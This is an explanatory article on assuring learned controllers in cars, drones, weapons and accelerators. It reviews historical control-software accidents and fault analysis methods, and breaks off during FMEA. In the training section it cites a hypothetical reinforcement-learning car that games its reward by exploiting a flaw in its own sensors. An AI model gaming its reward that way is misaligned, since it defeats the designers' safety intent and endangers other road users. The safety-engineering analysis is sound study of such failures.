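# Assurance of learned control software in safety-critical machines

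## Learned controllers and the traditional way of assuring control software

In safety engineering, assurance means producing evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed its methods for hand-written software, whose code a reviewer can trace line by line to a list of requirements. Some cars, drones and industrial plants now also use learned controllers, software that turns sensor readings into commands to a machine and gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. The code in a learned controller is a short, generic program for multiplying and adding numbers. The machine's behaviour depends on those numbers, often millions of them, which no person chose individually.

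### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the controller decides on a command, actuators such as brakes or motors carry the command out, and the sensors then measure the result. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review of work at the European particle physics laboratory, write the loop as three equations:

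xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t),  yₜ = h(xₜ, t),  uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t)

At time step t the machine is in state xₜ, the sensors report yₜ, the operator wants the state rₜ, and the controller issues the command uₜ. The function f stands for the physics of the machine, h for the sensors and κ for the controller. For a cooling plant that should settle near 30°C, κ can be a line or two of arithmetic. If κ is a neural network instead, the plant has a learned controller. The network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a grid of numbers (the weights) and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights. Because the controller sits in a loop, a wrong command at one step changes what the sensors report at the next.

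In a car or a drone, the control loop has more steps between sensing and action. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) follow information from the sensors through neural perception to a model of the surroundings, then to planning, and back to physical action. They argue that information can get lost at each boundary between these steps, so a high score for one network does not establish that the whole machine behaves safely.

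### How a controller learns

In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task, pair each sensor reading with the command the person gave at that moment, and train the network to reproduce that command. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues trained a network this way to steer a car directly from raw camera images, with no separate software for finding lanes or planning a path. The method is limited by what the recordings contain. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's main safety standard, that a training set can under-represent dangerous situations because they are rare.

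Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error, usually in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. A scoring rule, called the reward function, grades the results of the network's actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that scored well. Researchers at CERN have tried the method for steering particle beams. The risk comes from the scoring rule. Salay and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that loses points for driving too close to other vehicles and learns to exploit a flaw in its own sensors so that they no longer register the closeness.

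Engineers can also train a network to copy an existing controller. Sometimes that controller is a decision table, which stores the best action, computed in advance, for every combination of circumstances. The table may be too large for the onboard computer, and a network that reproduces it takes far less memory. Researchers did this for aircraft collision avoidance. In a related method, a network imitates a controller that solves an optimisation problem afresh at every step, as in a CERN study of a cooling tower. A decision table is especially useful for assurance because it supplies the right answer for every entry, which human recordings and reward functions do not. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses such a reference for a complete sweep, in which the computer runs through every allowed input at a fixed resolution and compares each output with the correct one.

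### Where learned parts steer machines in 2026

However the training was done, it matters which part of the control loop is learned. A learned perception component describes the surroundings ("pedestrian, 30 metres ahead") and leaves the decision to other software. For example, the automatic brake in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a trained model to detect pedestrians and conventional, fixed logic to work the brakes. Other learned components issue commands directly or plan the path that the machine follows.

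Driverless taxis are the most visible product in service that uses learned control. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, opened its cars to the public in three more US cities in September 2026, bringing the total to 14, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By the end of the year it was in 15 markets and had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The cars use learning for more than perception. Slides by Tsui (2026), the head of the company's machine-learning platform, in *ML at Waymo*, show a model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) places the design between a modular system, which engineers assemble from separate parts,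 and an end-to-end system, in which one learned model turns sensor data into commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim because its competitors sell such systems.

Tesla is one of them, having scrapped its old driving code for an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Twelve EU countries had approved the system, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, by 20 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). The system accelerates, brakes and steers, but the human remains the driver; Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after the German transport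 ministry objected to it for that reason, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland*. Salay and colleagues had advised in 2017 that the car standard should not encourage end-to-end learning, because assessors understand a complex system by breaking it into components with known functions, and an end-to-end model has no stable components.

Armies use learned parts in weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small Ukrainian attack drone that dozens of military units already use. Its makers trained a neural network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot flies the drone and selects the target, then the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation,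 reports that Russian operators went further on 6 July 2026, launching drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without a radio link or a designated target. The software on one drone most likely steered for propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. Both weapons show how closely perception and command can be linked. If guidance software flies at whatever the recognition network has marked, a recognition error steers the drone towards the wrong object.

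Other systems are still experiments. The US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production in June 2026, but it took delivery of the first two aircraft to test how they might fly alongside crewed fighters. The CERN controllers are also experimental, as is EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns camera data directly into planned paths.

### The traditional chain for an automatic brake

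*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the complete safety documents for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. This function is simple enough to follow from start to finish. SMIRK uses learned pedestrian recognition and runs only in a simulator, but its engineers began as they would have for any brake.

They started with hazards, which are states of the machine that can lead to harm. Aviation engineers call these failure conditions. SMIRK has two hazards. It may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake hard for no reason, which the group called ghost braking. This can kill too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The car standard, ISO 26262, counts only harm from malfunctions as a hazard. Salay and colleagues found that too narrow, since a driver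 who stops watching the road because the automation works so well is in danger even if nothing has malfunctioned.

The next step is to decide how much rigour each hazard calls for, which depends on the distinction between random and systematic faults. A random fault is a part wearing out or breaking, such as a valve in the brake line. Engineers can count how often valves fail, and they can fit a second valve as a backup. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, such as a wrong threshold in the code. It is present in every copy, so a second computer running the same code will make the same mistake at the same moment. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation engineers therefore set numerical failure targets for hardware but not for software. For example, a minor failure condition, one that slightly adds to the crew's workload,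 may occur on average no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. For software, the aviation guidelines instead call for a disciplined process of finding and correcting mistakes, which becomes stricter the more harm a failure could do.

That grade of rigour is called the integrity level, or DAL in aviation, ASIL in cars and SIL in industry. In cars it runs from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Engineers assign a level to each hazard, and every requirement derived from the hazard inherits it. The level determines which techniques the standard recommends. At ASIL C, the car standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel channels.

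The group next set the requirements. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The group defined "imminent" by the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, and set the limit at four seconds. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the limit is 60 metres. Such requirements hold only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. SMIRK's domain covers a narrow selection of situations on rural roads.

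A programmer then writes the code. In a hand-written braking program, the central line might apply the brakes if the time to collision is under four seconds and the object is a pedestrian. The programmer records which requirement each line fulfils, so a reviewer can find any requirement the code doesn't fulfil and any code that serves no requirement.

Testing goes in the opposite direction, from single units of code up to the whole car. Testers check behaviour on either side of each limit, say at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. The weakest form requires every statement to run at least once. A stricter form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The central line of the brake's code has two conditions, so three tests are enough: a pedestrian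 at close range, a pedestrian far away, and some other object at close range.

Finally, the manufacturer presents the evidence to an assessor or a public authority, which approves this version of the brake for this use. If the programmer later corrects a line of code, engineers work out which other parts depend on it and retest them.

### What learning disturbs

Most of this chain stays intact when the brake uses a learned pedestrian detector. A reviewer can still read the four-second rule in the code. But a neural network now determines whether the object is a pedestrian, and Borg and colleagues had to state its requirements as rates. The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, and it may miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres.

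A rate of that kind looks like a figure for random faults, but it measures something else. A frozen model, one that no longer learns in service, gives the same output every time it receives the same input. If it misses a certain pedestrian in a certain image, it will miss that pedestrian in that image for ever, and so will every other copy. Its faults, as Pai argues, are therefore systematic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) traces the trouble with certifying neural networks partly to outputs that vary for the same input, but for a frozen model Pai's account is the better one. Chance enters only through the world, which determines the inputs that turn up. Pai writes the probability of a wrong output as

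Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where y is the correct output for the input x, the sum runs over all possible inputs, 1(x) equals one if the model gets x wrong and zero if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use.

The second factor is the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at dusk (invented figures). In a fleet that meets 5% of its pedestrians at dusk, it misses about 2 in 1,000 overall. In a fleet that meets 40% of them at dusk, the same detector, with the same weights, misses almost 9 in 1,000. This is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training conditions and those it meets in use. It can happen inside the operational design domain, as in this example, or take the machine outside it.

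The traditional chain rests on four assumptions that learning disturbs.

1. Engineers can write the requirements down in full. Nobody has a complete written definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so a set of examples does much of the work of a specification, and any such set leaves cases out.

2. Reviewers can trace the code to the requirements. A network's weights produce its behaviour jointly, and a reviewer cannot point to the ones that fulfil the requirement to brake for a person standing still.

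3. Tests can cover the structure of the code. A single image sends the computer through nearly every line of a typical network's program, so full coverage proves very little, and Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques that ISO 26262 lists for single software units do not apply to learned components at all.

4. A repair changes only what the engineer meant to change. The usual repair for a learned component is to train it again, and even a slightly different training set can rearrange the inside of the network arbitrarily, which makes it hard to reuse the earlier safety evidence.

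## Accidents caused by hand-written control software in machines and weapons

Readable code does not prevent fatal accidents. Hand-written software contributed to overdoses in hospitals, a missed interception in a war and two airliner crashes. In each case investigators could trace the accident to particular instructions or a particular requirement, and they relied heavily on being able to read the software. Early reports also blamed software for the accident at Lohatlha in South Africa, but the official inquiry found a broken part.

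### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the machine used magnets to spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper ones, it fired a more intense beam at a target, which converted the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, and in a third position it held a mirror that helped staff line up the patient. The machine was dangerous if the intense beam came on with the wrong equipment in its path, because the beam then struck the patient in a concentrated stream.

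AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the US and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the effects. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are devices that block a dangerous action until a condition holds. AECL left many of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One person wrote that software over several years, and it included routines from older machines.

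The best-documented overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program did in that time:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the keyboard routine recorded that data entry was complete.
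2. The data-entry routine read the mode, still X-rays, from one half of a shared variable. It set the beam accordingly and started to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine ran several times during those eight seconds and should have checked each time for corrections. At the end of its first run it cleared the flag that switched the check on, so the program missed every later correction.
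4. Another routine read the other half of the shared variable, which now held the corrected mode, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished and the program went on to the next phase. Nothing in it compared the beam settings with the turntable.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two concurrent routines acts first. The screen showed "beam ready". The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over about one square centimetre. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's detectors, so the display showed a dose far below the prescribed one, with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired the beam again.

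A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if the variable Class3 was not zero. While the machine waited for other preparations to finish, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to Class3 on each pass. The variable occupied one byte, which holds numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of these moments, with the mirror still in the beam's path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. A command given at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero in Class3, so a clinic could work for months without trouble. AECL repaired the fault by storing a fixed non-zero number in Class3 instead of adding one.

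AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a harmful event to the failures that could cause it. The tree assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis explicitly excluded remaining programming errors and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or to random disturbances such as alpha particles. It therefore covered only random faults in the computer and left out systematic ones such as the race condition and the counter fault.

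Reading the code was not enough to find the faults. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they discovered that the speed of typing mattered. AECL reproduced the fault only after Hager explained this, and the mechanism was then found in the code. Leveson and Turner report that at Yakima, AECL checked the hardware for a week before it turned to the software and found the counter. The company refused to show its source code to the hospitals, so most of the people at risk had no way to read the program.

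A machine with a learned controller could have the same race condition, because ordinary code still collects the sensor readings and passes them to the network. A bug in that code could combine a new camera image with an old speed reading, and investigators would find it as AECL did. If the weights themselves produced a wrong combination of beam and turntable position, an investigator could still vary the inputs until the fault returned, as Hager did, and a frozen model would repeat it reliably. But engineers could not correct the fault as AECL did, because a network contains no variable like Class3 for them to find and fix.

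### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, whether software was to blame, and the GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concluded that it was. Patriots also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but the main issue there was operator override.

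The fault lay in the range gate, the part of the sky that the system searched to confirm a detection. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where a real Scud would be at the next detection, based on the missile's velocity and the time since the radar had last detected it. The system then searched only that area. If it found an object there, it counted the object as a confirmed missile. Otherwise, it treated the first detection as a false alarm.

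The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and continues in the same pattern. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the number off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as

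0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

which is too small by about one part in a million. The clock therefore fell behind by the same proportion. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

The distance the gate moved is the timing error multiplied by the Scud's speed. GAO puts this distance at 687 metres after 100 hours, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But in the same document GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which Florida State University uses in its own calculation. At that speed, the gate would have moved about 575 metres.

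| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which by GAO's figures happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

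Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. A tracking calculation uses the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same slow clock, the errors almost cancel. If the pulses were one second apart (an invented figure) and the computer used the inaccurate conversion for both, it would get 0.999999 seconds, which is harmless. According to Skeel, programmers had written a more accurate conversion subroutine but had failed to insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. After 100 hours, one second became 1.3433 seconds, and the radar searched more than half a kilometre from the missile. Skeel does not identify his informants, but his account, unlike GAO's, explains why an error of one part in a million mattered.

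The Patriot's designers expected it to move every few hours and to face aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In the Gulf it stayed in one place, ran for days and faced targets more than twice as fast. On 11 February Israeli users reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to running time, Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit with a single multiplication. GAO found that they never did, because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software was ready on 16 February but reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student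 paper that draws on later congressional testimony, adds that the cassettes carrying the software had reached Riyadh by the 24th but were not shipped at the highest priority.

GAO's investigators had no recording from the battery, because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder and American commanders had decided against portable ones for fear that they would shut the system down. The investigators instead examined the assembly code for tracking and the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and repeated the calculations behind the correction. They could use the code to calculate the size of the error at any hour of operation, including the hour of the attack, but not to determine whether an interceptor would have destroyed the Scud. Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

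Learned controllers also run on computers with limited precision, and they may receive the time from a hand-written clock routine, so the rounding error could recur. But engineers could not predict its effect on a network by simple multiplication. If they know that an error is proportional to running time, they can calculate the error after 100 hours from the error after eight. A network that shows a small error after eight hours might show the same error after 100, or fail suddenly at 30, and nobody could tell which without a formula or tests at those running times. Engineers also could not search a network for missed repairs as they can in hand-written code, where a programmer can list every place that converts the time and check each one. After an accident, investigators might have nothing to examine if the machine had no data recorder.

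### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatlha, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun, fired out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and injuring about 15. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun, which was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

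The software explanation appeared within days. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although the army's spokesman said in the same article that people there assumed a mechanical problem. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quoted a suspicion that the army had rushed the testing of upgrades to the gun. This suspicion is a reason to look for a software fault, but it isn't evidence of one. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), an analyst at Jane's, a defence publisher, suggested a mechanical cause, in which a jammed shell went off, ignited other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

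The official board of inquiry found another mechanical failure. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, presented its results in January 2008, as Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota*. On gun 124, the connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects the hand drive. The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigation also pointed to a mechanical fault, according to Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*.

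The documented explanation is therefore mechanical, and nothing in the official findings supports the popular story of a robot that turned on its crew. Accounts of the burst differ. IOL's *9 killed in army horror* described hundreds of shells, Lekota told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht's account has eight shells fired in two seconds after the gun swung 90 degrees to the left. Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the information he had suggested the gun was missing end-stops, parts that keep it from turning beyond a set arc. He disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. If he was right, two safeguards failed at Lohatlha: the reporting of a known weak part, and a barrier that should have contained the gun when the part broke.

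After the Lohatlha accident, commentators blamed software without evidence, but the board found a sheared connection. AECL had made the opposite error after one of the Therac-25 overdoses, when it blamed a switch without evidence although software was the more likely cause. A pin could shear in the same way in a gun with a learned controller, and metal fragments would be equally good evidence of it, but it would be harder to rule out the controller as the cause. If engineers can read a hand-written program, they can check whether any path through it commands a 90-degree swing while the gun is firing. For a learned controller, they would need a record of the commands it gave, or they would have to test a very large number of inputs and would still not be certain.

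### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX jets, and in both crashes a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that they would have made the aircraft unstable in some rare situations. Boeing wanted to avoid a new type certificate and extra pilot training, so it added MCAS, software that lowered the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was too steep. Beyond a certain angle, a wing stalls and loses lift. A vane on the fuselage measures the angle of attack.

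According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators found MCAS relied too heavily on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

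On the Lion Air jet, that sensor reported a steep angle in normal flight because a workshop had failed to calibrate the second-hand replacement properly. According to The Independent, nobody tested it adequately before fitting it. The autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle was high, so MCAS moved the stabiliser. The software did what its designers had specified, but the requirement was mistaken because it let one faulty sensor trigger a powerful command. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in requirements, and that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual.

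Boeing's hazard analysis classed the effect of unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as "major", one grade above minor and two below catastrophic. According to the passage AirInsight quotes, Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously at this grade. The classification makes sense only if pilots reliably stop the movement before it becomes dangerous. Investigators quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) said Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses had followed industry guidelines but proved wrong.

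The crews tried to override MCAS. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it. They switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. The next day's captain, who had no such help, countered with the trim switches on his control wheel and kept the aircraft flying for a while, but MCAS acted again after each correction. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but then could not turn the stabiliser by hand at that speed. When the power came back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived.

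The Lion Air pilots had little chance of diagnosing the problem because their manuals and training did not cover MCAS, and a warning that should have shown a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the recommendations included that Boeing activate this warning and redesign MCAS to suit a wider range of pilots. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the pilots' performance. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the final report.

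Because the requirement was explicit, investigators could state in one sentence when MCAS acts and compare that with the flight. A learned controller could also depend on a single sensor, without anyone having chosen that design. If engineers train a network with readings from two sensors that always agree in the training data, the network can reach a perfect score by using only one of them, and nobody will notice until the sensors disagree. Investigators could still diagnose this by replaying the recorded flight with a corrected reading and seeing whether the command changes. This would explain what happened on that flight, but it would not give them a full list of the conditions under which the controller acts, which the designers of MCAS had written down for their system. The size of the command is easier to control, since a few lines of ordinary code can limit how far any controller,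 learned or not, may move the stabiliser.

### Lessons for learned controllers

The strongest lesson is the value of independent interlocks, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a controlled comparison. Both machines contained the same data-entry bug. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew whenever new students practised on the Therac-20, and he traced the failures to unusual ways of editing the prescription. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug that killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance there. A consultant to the hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, had recommended an independent check of the Therac-25's turntable in September 1985, sixteen months before the last overdose. AECL added one only in 1987, along with a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

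Such a circuit works just as well when the faulty command comes from a neural network, because it measures only the radiation. But it has to be separate from the control software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Interlocks also need a danger that a simple device can measure, such as a radiation dose or the direction of a gun barrel. No comparable measurement shows that a car is about to misjudge a pedestrian.

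Software that worked in one setting also needs new evidence of safety in another. AECL reused routines from machines whose hardware had masked the routines' errors, and the US Army used the Patriot, which was meant for short deployments, in a long one. Leveson and Turner argue that reuse does not guarantee safety, because safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software in it. The problem is worse for a learned controller, because the conditions a network depends on may appear only in its training data, whereas anyone who examined the Patriot's program could see its 24-bit limit. The operational design domain for a learned controller should therefore include hours of continuous running and the state of the sensors, as well as weather and roads.

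AECL's use of numbers did direct harm. After the overdose at Hamilton in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault, suspected a switch and redesigned it. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December, a patient at Yakima developed strange burns after an overdose. Leveson and Turner report that the staff considered an overdose but rejected the idea, partly because of AECL's claim. Engineers can measure a learned component's error rate, so they have better grounds for a figure than AECL had for 10⁻¹¹. But under Pai's formula, any such rate depends on how often each input occurs, so a figure given without those conditions should be trusted no more than AECL's.

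Human responses need testing as much as components do. At Tyler the machine stopped so often for trivial reasons that the operator pressed the key to proceed as a matter of routine, and nothing on the dose display gave her reason to hesitate. A useful test would put ordinary operators in front of the real displays, with misleading readings and no warning of which fault is coming. The 737 MAX accidents suggest that operators also need to know what the automation does. Boeing could have given pilots a page listing the three conditions under which MCAS activates and how to switch it off. The maker of a learned controller can supply the switch and describe how the controller behaved in tests, but cannot list as completely the circumstances in which it will act.

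## Fault analysis before a learned controller enters service

Investigators looked for the causes of the Therac-25 and Patriot failures after people had died. In a fault analysis, engineers look for possible causes of failure before a machine enters service. They widely use three methods, each of which is hard to apply for a different reason when part of the machine is learned.

The example here is a car much like the one Borg and colleagues simulated, with a camera, a learned pedestrian detector and a hand-written braking program that applies the four-second rule. It has the same two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

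### Fault trees

The top event in this car's fault tree is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". The analyst works down from it to basic events, which need no further breakdown. *PFL* (2023), a paper on a formal logic for fault trees, notes that the US aviation and nuclear regulators require them.

Gates connect the events. Below an OR gate, any one event is enough: the car fails to brake if the camera is dead, the computer crashes, the brakes fail or the detector misses the pedestrian. Below an AND gate, all the events must happen together, as when a car loses both of its brake circuits. For rare, independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the arithmetic is

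OR: P ≈ p₁ + p₂ + …  AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose that in a million emergencies the camera, the computer and the brakes each fail once, and the detector misses 100 pedestrians (invented figures). The car then fails to brake 103 times, and the detector causes 97% of these failures. The result depends almost entirely on the detector's miss rate, which no parts catalogue lists.

Engineers developed fault trees mainly for hardware and its fault rates, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out. Recommended practice in aviation leaves software errors out of the tree altogether, and the Therac-25's fault tree shows what can happen when analysts put in numbers without evidence. Pai departs from that practice for a learned component, on the grounds that its error rate under stated conditions is a meaningful probability. His example is a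 system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. He works from the tree down to the network:

1. The fault tree allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
2. The network examines 12 images in a row, and ordinary code confirms the sign if at least six of them show it. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven images or more.
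3. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
4. A p of 0.124 uses up the whole allowance, so Pai sets the limit at 0.1.

At that limit the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000, well inside the allowance. But the images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light moments apart, so whatever confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, the system fails once in 10 approaches, which is 2,000 times as often.

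Pai concedes the point but defends the formula as a way to set requirements, and says that engineers must check the finished detector on real, correlated images. This defence works only if engineers test whole sequences as strictly as single images, because a detector can stay within the limit for each image and still exceed the overall allowance many times over. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) also assumes independence in a fault tree for a car's brake, but acknowledges that this is not strictly true because each observation depends on what the car did a moment earlier.

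*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) builds fault trees for hazardous braking caused by missed objects, underestimated speed or both. When several elements use the same input, the diagram is no longer a tree, and an analyst who multiplies the probabilities of its branches as if they were independent will get the wrong answer.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA works in the opposite direction, from the parts up. For each part, analysts list the ways it can fail, with the causes and effects of each. They then rate each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs (O), how severe it is (S) and how hard it is to detect (D). The product O × S × D is the risk priority number, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

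The camera's faults, such as a fogged lens, a broken cable or a dead sensor, are easy to list. The detector's computer can also break, but the most important failure is a wrong answer when nothing has broken and the network has calculated exactly what its weights specify.

Analysts can list a learned controller's possible wrong outputs instead of its broken parts. A pedestrian detector, for example, can miss a person, report one too late, put one in the wrong place, report one who is not there, or lose one for a few images. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) takes this approach to a learned sign recogniser and ranks its misreadings by their consequences in different driving scenarios. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h, for instance, could lead to dangerous speeding. A recogniser that distinguishes 40 signs can mistake one for another in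 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways, which a team can list in full.

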